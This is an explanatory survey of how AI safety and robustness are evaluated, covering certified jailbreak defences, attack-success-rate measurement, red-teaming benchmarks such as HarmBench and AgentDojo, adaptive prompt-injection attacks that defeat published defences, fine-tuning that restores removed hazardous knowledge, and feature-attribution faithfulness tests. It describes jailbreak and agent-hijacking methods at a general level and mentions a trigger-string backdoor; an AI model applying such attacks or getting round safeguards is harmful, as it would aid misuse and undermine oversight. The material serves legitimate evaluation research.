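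More importantly, the limit does not apply to inputs that an attacker chooses. A model could pass every random test but give weapons instructions whenever a prompt contains one particular string.

For the same reason, a finite number of queries cannot prove that an unfamiliar model is robust, since another model could give the same answers to all of them and fail on other inputs. Queries can be enough if the evaluator can test every possible input or already knows the model's structure, as with the linear classifier in the previous section.

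SobolBox, a VNN-COMP entry, treats networks as black boxes and searches for their highest and lowest outputs. It found 355 valid counterexamples, but its developers accept that its "safe" verdicts are not proofs, because the search may have missed a more extreme output. The competition marked two of its answers incorrect.

### Guarantees for language models

Recent guarantees for language models are much narrower than a guarantee that an assistant will never give weapons instructions. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies bound propagation to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. It certifies that the model's most likely next token remains more likely than the other 50,256 tokens for every input within a small neighbourhood of the original.

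The method uses *zonotopes*, which describe several quantities in terms of shared unknowns. In the earlier example, x would be 1 + 0.1e, with e between −1 and 1. Both ReLU terms would also be 1 + 0.1e, so they would cancel. At one neighbourhood size, the method still failed to certify 25 of 50 samples because its bound on the less likely tokens was too loose. A successful proof also covers only one token, and an answer may contain hundreds.

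Verifying a small filter that screens prompts for a larger model is more practical. VNN-COMP included two such filters, each with about 4,000 parameters. One recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical queries. A separate language model first converts each sentence into numbers, and the verifier checks a box that contains many rewordings of the sentence. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, but it proved only 418 of the boxes safe and found counterexamples in the other 662. Some of those counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence. A new rewording could also fall outside a box that the verifier has proved safe.

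Other researchers have adapted smoothing to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. A defence called SmoothLLM randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the formula for its guarantee. If each altered copy independently has a probability q of defeating the jailbreak, the probability that at least half of N copies do so is:

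Σ C(N, t) × q^t × (1 − q)^(N − t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies from N. With nine copies and q = 0.8, the defence works 98% of the time.

To calculate q, SmoothLLM assumes that a jailbreak always fails if at least k of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this is rarely true, because the success rate of real attacks falls gradually as more characters change. Based on tests with two known types of attack, it instead assumes that such changes have at least a certain probability of defeating an attack. This guarantee is more realistic, but it may not hold for a new attack. For example, a persuasive argument in plain English might still work despite many typing errors.

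Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, limit how much of the prompt the attacker can change instead of making assumptions about particular attacks. Their system makes many copies of a prompt, keeps the fixed parts in each, randomly deletes much of the rest, and combines the results.

Suppose each copy keeps 10 of a harmful prompt's 100 tokens, and the attacker replaces three. About 73% of the possible copies contain none of the replacements, so the attack can affect at most 27%. If the model refused 80% of the copies before the attack, it will still refuse at least 53%, and the majority verdict stays the same. There are about 17 trillion possible copies, so a real system would use a random sample, and the guarantee would hold only at a chosen confidence level.

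Cheng and colleagues also had to fine-tune the model, Llama-3, to cope with the missing text. They report that the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the system kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. The 1.2% is a test result, not a certified limit. The certificate covers only prompts that differ from the original in a limited number of places, so it does not apply if an attacker writes a new one.

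## Testing the safeguards of language models

An attacker who wants weapons instructions from an AI assistant can rewrite the request completely, so a limit on how much the input may change, like the one used for images, makes little sense. The threat model instead specifies what the attacker can do, such as how many messages they may send and whether they see anything besides the replies. The assistant is robust if nothing the attacker can do within those rules gets it to help.

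*Agents*, language models that can use tools such as email or banking software, can also fail by taking an action that nobody authorised. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker puts instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes prompt injections, where the user is usually the victim, from jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker.

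An assistant that refused everything would pass any test of this kind, so evaluators also have to measure how well it handles harmless requests.

### Attack success rate

The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of test cases in which an attack makes the model do what it should not. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that a test case is usually one of the attacker's goals, rather than a single attempt. For n harmful requests, with K attempts at each:

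Attack success rate = (1/n) × the number of requests for which the judge marks at least one of the K responses as a failure

The result depends on the requests, the number of attempts and the judge, as well as on the model.

Some requests in published tests are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The study that introduced the set reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for prompts about political activities. But of the ten prompts in that category, only one clearly required a breach of OpenAI's policy to answer. Seven were borderline and two were acceptable.

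### The number of attempts

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 1% and K = 100, this is about 63%. The same model could therefore have an attack success rate of 1% or 63%, depending on whether the evaluator allows one attempt or 100.

This calculation works for a single request but can be wrong for an average across requests. If one request in 100 always succeeds and the others never do, the average is also 1%, but only that one request succeeds however often the attacker tries. Evaluators therefore need to repeat each request.

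In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested repeated attempts to hijack an agent, using five malicious tasks that an attacker might give it. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every task had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, the rate after 25 attempts would have been almost 100%, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. CAISI suggests reporting results for each task separately, partly because running a malicious program does far more damage than sending a harmless email.

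Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% with 392 tries per request and another scored 31% with one try. They also submitted the 160 prompts to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, without a jailbreak but using a setting that makes its answers more random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% with about as many tries, although the judges were not identical. A new jailbreak method should therefore have to outperform resubmitting the same prompt.

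### The judge

The judge may be a person, a program or, most often, another language model. If it catches a share t of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of acceptable responses, and the true failure rate is a, then on average:

Reported rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

If 10 of 1,000 attempts to bypass a model's safeguards succeed, a judge that catches all 10 but has a 2% false-positive rate will also flag about 20 of the 990 acceptable responses. The evaluator will then report a success rate of about 3% instead of 1%, and two-thirds of the reported successes will be false. Safer models need a more accurate judge because false positives make up a larger share of the reported successes when fewer attempts succeed.

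Repeated attempts make a judge's false positives a bigger problem. If a judge wrongly flags about 2% of acceptable responses and its mistakes are independent, there is an 87% chance that it flags at least one of 100 acceptable responses to a request. This may help explain a result in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), where an attack that tries many variations of each prompt appeared to be the most successful of those tested. After correction for the judge's false positives, it had the lowest success rate.

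Judges can also distort comparisons between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each fail half the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each model's responses. But it reports failure rates of 60% for the first model and 46% for the second, because it is more likely to flag the first model's responses, whether or not they are harmful. The researchers recommend that evaluators report a judge's error rates separately for each model and attack method.

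### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

*HarmBench* (2024) introduced a standard set of harmful requests and used it to compare 18 automated attack methods on 33 language models. A language model trained to imitate human verdicts judges whether each attack succeeded. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), this judge agrees with people about as well as GPT-4 does. It records only success or failure, and binary scores can exaggerate the danger when a model doesn't refuse but gives a response of little use.

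HarmBench also tests only one message at a time. Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared single-message attacks with longer conversations on 15 models. The attack success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by almost 35 percentage points for Nova Lite. A single-message test is therefore a poor measure of how well a model resists attacks in a longer conversation.

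*JailbreakBench* (2024) accepts any kind of attack, including white-box and adaptive ones, and publishes the prompts so that others can reproduce the results. However, developers can also train their models on these prompts. Stanford AIMS, a catalogue of benchmark results, lists JailbreakBench as saturated, which usually means scores are too close to the limit to separate the best models.

### AILuminate

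MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs a jailbreak benchmark called AILuminate. It measures the *resilience gap*, the share of safe responses to plain requests minus the share when the same requests are part of a jailbreak. In version 0.5, from 2025, MLCommons tested 39 models, and all did worse under attack. It did not disclose which results belonged to which model.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) names the eight open-weight models tested. The tests used 24 requests in each of 11 categories, and the paper reports results for 11 jailbreak methods. The table shows some of the results.

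| Category | Unsafe responses to plain requests | Unsafe responses under attack | Resilience gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

Role-play and similar templates were the most effective kind of attack, with 35.7% unsafe responses, while encoding tricks and small alterations to the text produced between 12.0% and 14.9%. The figures for plain requests come from small samples. Each category has 192 responses (24 requests to each of eight models), so 1.56% is three responses.

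The judge gives each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for whether it provides practical help. In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the response unsafe, so an answer that condemns an attack but explains how to carry it out still fails.

When Maple and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human ones, the judge missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. These error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. By the formula above, a judge with these rates would report at least 37.9% of responses as unsafe, even for a perfectly safe model, but the reported rate under attack was 18.65%. The judge must have flagged a smaller share of safe responses on the benchmark than among the responses people checked. Without knowing that share, nobody can calculate the true rates, and Maple and colleagues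 warn against treating the reported ones as precise.

Three of the larger models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave fewer unsafe responses when attacked than when not attacked. This would be a sign of robustness only if the models recognised the jailbreaks. They may instead have failed to understand the disguised requests, or the judge may have failed to understand disguised answers.

MLCommons keeps the attack prompts secret so that developers cannot train on them, though authorised auditors can see them. Other readers have to trust that the attacks were good.

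### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (2024) tests agents' vulnerability to prompt injection with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. The agent works in a simulated office, bank, travel service or messaging system. While it carries out a task for its user, it comes across text with instructions to do something else, such as transfer money to an attacker.

A program then checks whether the money moved. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that this check avoids the unreliability of language models as judges. It works because an unauthorised payment is easier to define than a harmful answer.

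AgentDojo has had other faults. CAISI had to fix several bugs in the benchmark's scenarios. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the attacker's text sometimes replaces information that the agent needs. For example, an agent cannot pay a bill that the injection has overwritten, so it fails the user's task even if it ignores the attacker. AgentDojo also allows only one attempt per test case by default, and its designers describe the attacks they included as relatively simple.

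### Why fixed attacks overstate robustness

A fixed set of attacks can show only that a model resists those attacks. The developer may have trained the model to refuse them, and a real attacker will try something else. The evaluator therefore needs adaptive attacks, as with image classifiers, and should keep changing them until one works or the budget runs out.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, using automated searches and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The original evaluations of most of the defences had found attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. One defence, called prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after any untrusted text to keep the agent focused on it. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against such defences as little as 1% of the time,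 but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

CAISI got a similar result with an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases, while the best new one, which CAISI developed with the UK AI Security Institute, succeeded in 81%. The team designed the new attacks using some of the office tasks and measured their success on others, so the improvement was not limited to the tasks used in the design. The attacks also worked in the other three settings.

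Newer models are also vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Dziemian (2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models without the user noticing. At least one attempt succeeded against each model.

The result of an adaptive test depends on the attackers' skill and budget, so models tested by different teams are hard to compare. One solution is to report what a successful attack costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, looks for *universal* jailbreaks, which work for many different requests, in chemical, biological and cyber attacks. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but found them for both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Fixed sets of attacks are still useful for checking whether a new version of a model has become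 vulnerable to an old attack.

### What more access adds

An evaluator who sees only refusals cannot easily tell whether one prompt came closer to bypassing the safeguards than another. Output probabilities can show this because they measure how likely the model was to begin a different answer. An automated search can then build on the more promising prompts.

Gradients help less with text than with images, because a pixel can be made slightly brighter but a token can only be replaced by another token. A gradient attack therefore calculates a direction using the numbers that represent the tokens, then switches to a real token, which may not have the expected effect. Nasr and colleagues note that one well-known attack makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to optimise about 20 tokens. They consider such attacks unreliable and generally prefer methods that search through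 text directly. Against one defence on HarmBench, their gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time, and a method that trains another language model to write the attacks succeeded 98%.

An evaluator who can alter a model's activations can find attacks with less computation, because the attacks don't have to consist of real words. In experiments by Che and colleagues, attacks on activations took 600 forward and 600 backward passes through the model, while a well-known gradient attack on prompts took at least 5,120 forward passes. A successful attack on activations shows that the model can still produce the harmful answer, though perhaps no prompt would put it in the same internal state.

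Fine-tuning goes further by changing the weights, and it was even cheaper. However, a model may resist fine-tuning only because it no longer works properly. One method that Che and colleagues tested held accuracy on the hazardous biology questions to 0.36 under the strongest tampering attack, much lower than with any other method. But it also lowered the model's conversation score from 0.78 to 0.12, and the model often had difficulty writing fluently. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of standard tampering tests, therefore measures general ability as well as harmful answers.

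### Whether tampering predicts failures under new prompts

Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering attacks help predict how well a model will resist prompt attacks that the evaluator has not tried. They used known prompt attacks as stand-ins for unknown ones, and predicted the highest success that any of them would have on each of 65 models. The correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.77 when the predictions used the results of four other prompt attacks, and 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks. The share of variation explained therefore rose from about 59% to 69%, a useful but modest improvement.

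The tampering attacks whose success tracked that of prompt attacks were fairly mild ones, such as altering activations, removing the least important weights, or fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia articles. Fine-tuning on biology papers did at least as well as the prompt attacks on nearly every model, so it was more useful as a cautious upper estimate of their success.

The evidence is limited because 64 of the 65 models descend from the same small model and are snapshots from only eight training runs. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with jailbreaks on nine other models. Fine-tuning again tended to outperform prompt attacks, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation between them. Tampering results on one biology test also did not strongly predict results on another, so they may be a poor guide to a model's weaknesses on other subjects.

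### Customers cannot change the weights

A developer could object that tampering tests are unfair to a closed model, because its customers cannot alter its activations or weights. Che and colleagues reply that a safety test should be harsher than normal use. This is only partly convincing, because we can't measure how much harsher tampering is. Nobody knows how many prompts are equivalent to one step of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also defeated every unlearning method that left the model useful, so failing this test does little to distinguish a dangerous product from a safe one.

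But failing the fine-tuning test does refute the claim that the model no longer has the dangerous knowledge. For most of the methods for removing it, a single step of fine-tuning restored much of the lost accuracy. That step used only 64 passages of non-hazardous biology, which are unlikely to have contained the answers. If a model fails, the product's safety would depend on customers not finding the right prompt, on any filters, and on the weights staying secret. A developer who relies on these should have to provide evidence for each. If fine-tuning doesn't restore the knowledge and the model still works well, that is stronger evidence of removal than any number of prompts that fail to elicit it.

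### Testing filters separately

Suppose a language model gives harmful answers to 20% of the attack prompts in a test set, and a separate filter misses 10% of the prompts in the same set. If the two fail independently, 2% of the attacks succeed. If every prompt that gets past the filter also works on the model, 10% succeed. Evaluators have to test the model and filter together because they can't calculate the combined rate from the two separate rates.

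Evaluators should also test the model without the filter. An attack success rate of 2% for the whole product could come from a robust model with a weak filter, or from a weak model with a good filter. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, since the thief gets the model without the filter, or if the developer later changes the filter or turns it off for some customers. Separate tests also help with adaptive attacks, because evaluators can see whether the model or the filter blocked an attempt and change the attack accordingly.

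To test a language model without its filters, an evaluator needs the developer to provide a version with them turned off, but does not need the weights. Maple and colleagues designed their benchmark to work on systems with or without filters. They expect filters to help, and filtered products to do better still if the underlying model is more robust, but they have not yet published results that test this.

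A filter can also make a product less useful. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, an agent based on GPT-4o completed 61% of its users' tasks on AgentDojo while under attack. With a filter that tries to detect injections, it completed 32%.

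## Measuring whether an explanation matches the model

*Feature attributions* are explanations that give each input feature a score for its contribution to an output. A bank's software may use them to list how much each fact in an application counted towards a refusal, and a hospital's may use them to highlight the part of an X-ray that led to a diagnosis. To test whether the scores are faithful, evaluators usually change the features with high scores and check whether the output changes as much as the explanation implies. The result can depend on the replacement values they choose.

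### Attribution methods and the access they need

*Occlusion* hides one feature or image patch at a time and records how much the model's score for its answer falls. *LIME* hides many random combinations of features and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. The linear model's weights are the attributions.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) covers an image with many random masks and rates each pixel by the network's average score for the masked images in which that pixel stayed visible. In one of the paper's examples, a network identified both sheep and a cow in a photograph of sheep. The resulting map of pixel ratings showed that the network had mistaken a black sheep for the cow.

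*KernelSHAP* estimates *Shapley values*, which come from a game theory method for dividing a joint payoff among players. Suppose all the features start hidden and someone reveals them one by one. A feature's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the score when revealed, averaged over every possible order. With 30 features there are about a billion combinations, so KernelSHAP samples some of them.

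All four methods need only the model's output scores.

*Integrated Gradients* needs gradients. It moves in a straight line from a reference input x′ to the real input x, and averages the gradient along the way:

attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ between x′ and x

The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the two outputs. *Grad-CAM* makes a coarse heat map from the activations in one layer of an image network, giving more weight to those with a larger average gradient. Both methods need white-box or de facto white-box access. As with attacks, an evaluator could estimate the gradients for Integrated Gradients from queries, but this could take millions of queries per image.

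Explanations that use a model's internals can still be unfaithful. Many language models compute *attention weights*, which control how much each token draws on the others, and some researchers have treated these weights as attributions. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) cites a series of studies which found that attention weights do not generally explain predictions faithfully.

### Interactions and baselines

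Suppose a model's score is f = 3a + bc, and the input is a = b = c = 1, so the score is 4. To remove a feature, an evaluator has to replace its value with another, called the *baseline*. With a baseline of zero, removing a lowers the score by 3. Removing either b or c alone lowers it by 1 because bc becomes zero.

| Method, with a baseline of zero | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
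| Shapley values | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |

The occlusion scores add up to 5 although the output is only 4, because b and c *interact*. Together they add one point to the output, and occlusion counts that point once for each of them. Shapley values split the point equally, because whichever of b and c comes second adds all of it, and each comes second in half of the orders. Both sets of numbers are correct, but occlusion gives the effect of losing one feature, while Shapley values give each feature's share of the total.

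If the baseline is 1 for every feature, replacing any feature changes nothing, so every attribution is zero. If it is 1 for a and 0 for the others, all the attribution goes to b and c. An attribution therefore explains why the output differs from the output for a particular baseline. For a refused loan, the baseline could be an average applicant or one who was only just approved. For an image, it could be a grey square, a blurred copy or random noise.

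Replacing features separately can also create impossible inputs, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years of credit history. One alternative is to draw the replacement from people who resemble the applicant in other respects. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that the two approaches agree only if the features are independent. Drawing realistic replacements also requires outside-the-box access to data about the applicants.

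### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test of faithfulness that did not depend on what people consider important. If a network recognises a car partly by the road under it, an explanation that highlights the road is faithful, but it would score lower when compared with a box a person drew around the car.

Their *deletion* test removes the features in order of importance, starting with the highest attribution, and tracks the model's score. *Insertion* starts from the baseline and restores the features in the same order. With d features, the areas under the two curves are approximately:

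Deletion = (1/d) × Σ f(x with its top k features removed), for k = 1 to d

Insertion = (1/d) × Σ f(baseline with the top k features of x restored), for k = 1 to d

A good explanation has a low deletion score, because the model's score drops sharply early in the deletion, and a high insertion score. In the example, ranking the features a, b, c gives a deletion score of (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.33 and an insertion score of (3 + 3 + 4)/3 = 3.33. The ranking b, c, a does worse on both, with a deletion score of 2 and an insertion score of 1.67.

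These tests use only the order of the features, so they cannot distinguish the occlusion scores from the Shapley values, or from scores of 100, 2 and 2.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Some explanations just pick out the important parts of the input, such as a few phrases in a film review. DeYoung and colleagues test such a selection, or *rationale*, by deleting it and by deleting everything else. For a rationale R:

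Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

Sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

Here f is normally the probability of the predicted class. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the prediction depended on the rationale. A low sufficiency score is good, despite the name, because it means the rationale alone supports the prediction almost as well as the whole text.

| Rationale, for f = 3a + bc | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
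|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 1 |
| b and c | 1 | 3 |
| a and b | 4 | 1 |

Adding b to a rationale that already contains a makes it more comprehensive, because deleting b removes the joint effect of b and c, but it does not improve sufficiency, because b has no effect without c.

A rationale that included the whole text would score perfectly on both measures, so evaluators should compare rationales of similar length. One version of the test averages the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

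ERASER also includes seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each answer. DeYoung and colleagues use agreement with these marks to measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

### Infidelity

Deletion tests check the order of the attributions, while *infidelity* checks their size. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, treat an attribution as a prediction of how far the output will fall when the input changes, and measure the error:

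Infidelity = average of (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])² over random perturbations I

Here φ is the list of attributions, I is the list of amounts subtracted from each feature, and φ·I is the sum of each attribution times the amount subtracted from its feature. A lower score is better. The table shows the predictions for the example.

| Features set to zero | Actual fall | Occlusion predicts | Shapley values predict |
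|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| b and c together | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If the evaluator removes one feature at a time, occlusion has an infidelity of zero and the Shapley values have 0.17. If the evaluator always removes b and c together, occlusion has an infidelity of 1 and the Shapley values have zero. Yeh and colleagues show that many existing methods are optimal for some choice of perturbation, so the evaluator's choice partly determines which method scores best.

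### How much the baseline matters in practice

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) measured this problem on the image classifier ResNet-50. It compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and repeated the deletion test with 11 baselines, including black, the average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the baseline, so a researcher could make a favoured method look good by choosing a baseline that suits it.

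The same thing can happen in a linear model. Suppose f = 2p + q, with p = 1 and q = 3. Setting p to zero changes the output by 2 and setting q to zero changes it by 3, so q seems more important. But adding random noise to p changes the output twice as much as adding the same noise to q. Occlusion with a zero baseline ranks q first, which agrees with the first test, while a plain gradient ranks p first, which agrees with the second.

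Insertion rankings were much more stable, but because of a flaw in the test. It starts from an image with every pixel set to the baseline, and on average 80% of the score came from images very unlike the model's training data. An explanation can therefore score well simply by making the image look normal again quickly. Most of the deletion score came from images fairly similar to the training data, so Picard and colleagues think deletion could be reliable with a better baseline. Subtracting one score from the other, as some researchers had proposed, did not remove the dependence on the baseline.

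This casts doubt on some earlier comparisons between black-box and white-box methods. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) reports insertion scores for four image classifiers. RISE and Occlusion both need only queries. RISE had the highest score on all four classifiers, between 0.44 and 0.55, while Occlusion did worse than random attributions on three. RISE may be more faithful than the gradient methods it beat, but insertion scores cannot show this if they mostly measure how a classifier responds to strange images.

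Finding a better baseline is hard because a patch that looks empty to people may still affect a network's prediction. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that restoring an oval region on a plain background might lead a classifier to predict "balloon". They used a blurred background for insertion to reduce this problem. Picard and colleagues found that ResNet-50 confidently assigned classes to images containing only some common baselines.

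Filling the removed region with realistic content doesn't solve the problem either. If a model identifies a husky by the snow behind it, an image generator used to replace the snow may add more snow. The model's score for "husky" then stays high, even though the explanation was right that the model relied on the snow.

Picard and colleagues instead generate an image that brings the activations just before the model's last layer close to zero, so that the image carries almost no information for that model. This image removed information better than the usual baselines while staying closer to the training data. However, the method needs access to the model's internals, and the search may not find the best image. An evaluator who can only query the model should at least try several baselines and report whether the ranking changes.

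### Removing features and retraining

When a model fails on an image with half its pixels missing, it may have lost important information, or it may just never have seen such an image. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, separate the two with a test called *ROAR*, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Calculate attributions for every image in the training and test sets.
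2. Remove the highest-rated pixels, say the top 30%, from every image.
3. Train a new model on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times, then do the same for other percentages and other attribution methods.

A larger fall in accuracy suggests that the explanations found more important pixels. The test requires the training data and a lot of computation. Comparing ten methods at five percentages would take 250 rounds of training.

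*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) tested explanation methods on CIFAR-10 by removing the pixels each method selected. When Integrated Gradients or two other methods selected the pixels, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels in an image were gone. The pixels selected by Grad-CAM and several other methods did prove important.

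ROAR never tests the original model, so this does not show that Integrated Gradients was unfaithful. Suppose a loan classifier relies on annual income and ignores monthly income. A faithful explanation identifies annual income, but if the evaluator removes it and retrains, the new model can use monthly income and perform just as well. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of a test of whether a method finds the key features in the dataset.

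Neighbouring pixels also often carry much of the same information, so removing scattered pixels leaves much of that information in the image, while removing the areas marked by a smooth heat map takes out whole regions. This may explain Grad-CAM's slight lead over the paper's own method in the CIFAR-10 result, because the difference largely disappeared when that method's maps were smoothed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also finds a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and a related test. Retrained models can also learn from the pattern of the removed pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes. For example, if an explanation always removes the outline of a dog, a retrained model can learn to recognise dogs from the shape of the gap.

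### Scrambling the weights

An explanation of a trained model should change if someone destroys what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests this by replacing the weights with random ones, one layer at a time or cumulatively through the network, and comparing the heat maps before and after. For a linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient consists of the two weights, so it changes when they do and passes the test. A method that only traced the edges of objects would produce much the same map whatever the weights were.

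They also train a copy of the model on shuffled labels, so it can't learn anything true about the classes, and check that its explanations differ from the original model's. The first test needs white-box or de facto white-box access, and the second needs the training data.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that did not depend on the model's weights or training data, although they did well on other measures. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to the weights. For Integrated Gradients on one image network, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized.

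Passing this check is weak evidence of faithfulness. A method that used the weights only to generate random noise would pass, since new weights would give different noise. Failure is more informative, but whether a method fails can depend on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Guided Backpropagation passed a version of the test in which each image contained more than one object.

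### Models whose reasons are known

The modified test works because the researchers chose in advance which part of an image each model should use. They made images that each contained a digit and another shape, then trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. For the same image, a faithful map should highlight the digit for the first model and the shape for the second. Maps from plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both did this, and they also looked different from the maps for a model with random weights.

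Hooker and colleagues tested ROAR on artificial data in which they knew which features were informative. ROAR gave the right answer on this data. When they removed the useless features first, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and they began removing the informative ones.

A bank could test its explanation software by inventing loan applications in which repayment depends only on debt, training a copy of its classifier on them, and checking that the software identifies debt as the deciding factor. The evaluator would need access to the software but not to the real classifier.

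These tests have two weaknesses. First, a trained model may use a cue that its designers did not intend, so a faithful explanation would look wrong. Writing the model as a formula, like 3a + bc, avoids this problem, but the model is then much simpler than a real network. Second, a method can explain a small artificial model correctly and fail on a large one, so passing these tests supports the method in general, not any particular explanation of the bank's classifier.

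### What the benchmarks score

Several software packages and benchmarks collect these measures. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) describes Quantus as one of the most comprehensive, with over 30 metrics. In a comparison of such packages, Quantus covered six of 12 desirable properties of explanations, more than any other package. The 12 properties include faithfulness, stability when the input changes slightly, and compactness.

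OpenXAI measures faithfulness by adding random noise to features instead of removing them. Its *prediction gap on important features* is the average change in the output when the noise affects the top-ranked features, and it should be large. Its *prediction gap on unimportant features* is the average change when the noise affects the rest, and it should be small. Adding noise avoids the need for a baseline, but the evaluator has to choose the amount of noise.

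M4 focuses on faithfulness and applies the same metrics to image and text models. LATEC scores explanations of image and 3D models for faithfulness, robustness and complexity. A method could therefore rank first on LATEC partly because its explanations are simple or stable, and rank lower on M4.

A high score is also less informative if the developer has optimised for it. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) trained a network to produce attributions with the best possible insertion curves. On average, the network beat other methods on faithfulness as measured by these curves, and it passed the test with scrambled weights. This is useful if the curves measure what matters, but if insertion mainly rewards making strange images look normal, a network trained on it may learn to do that.

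### Criteria that rank explanations differently

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can reverse each other's rankings. It constructs a model with four features and a score of 20, and compares three explanations of its output.

| Attributions for the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
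|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three explanations is best on a different criterion. The first predicts exactly the effect of removing any single feature, but its top two features alone support the prediction poorly. Removing a feature never raises the model's score, so the disagreement between criteria does not depend on erratic model behaviour.

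One constructed example shows that reversals are possible but doesn't show that they are common. There is some evidence that metrics disagree in practice. Schiller and colleagues applied eight metrics to attributions that explain a model's uncertainty, using data on wine quality and handwritten digits, and concluded that no single metric was enough. They also cite earlier findings that faithfulness metrics can be statistically unreliable.

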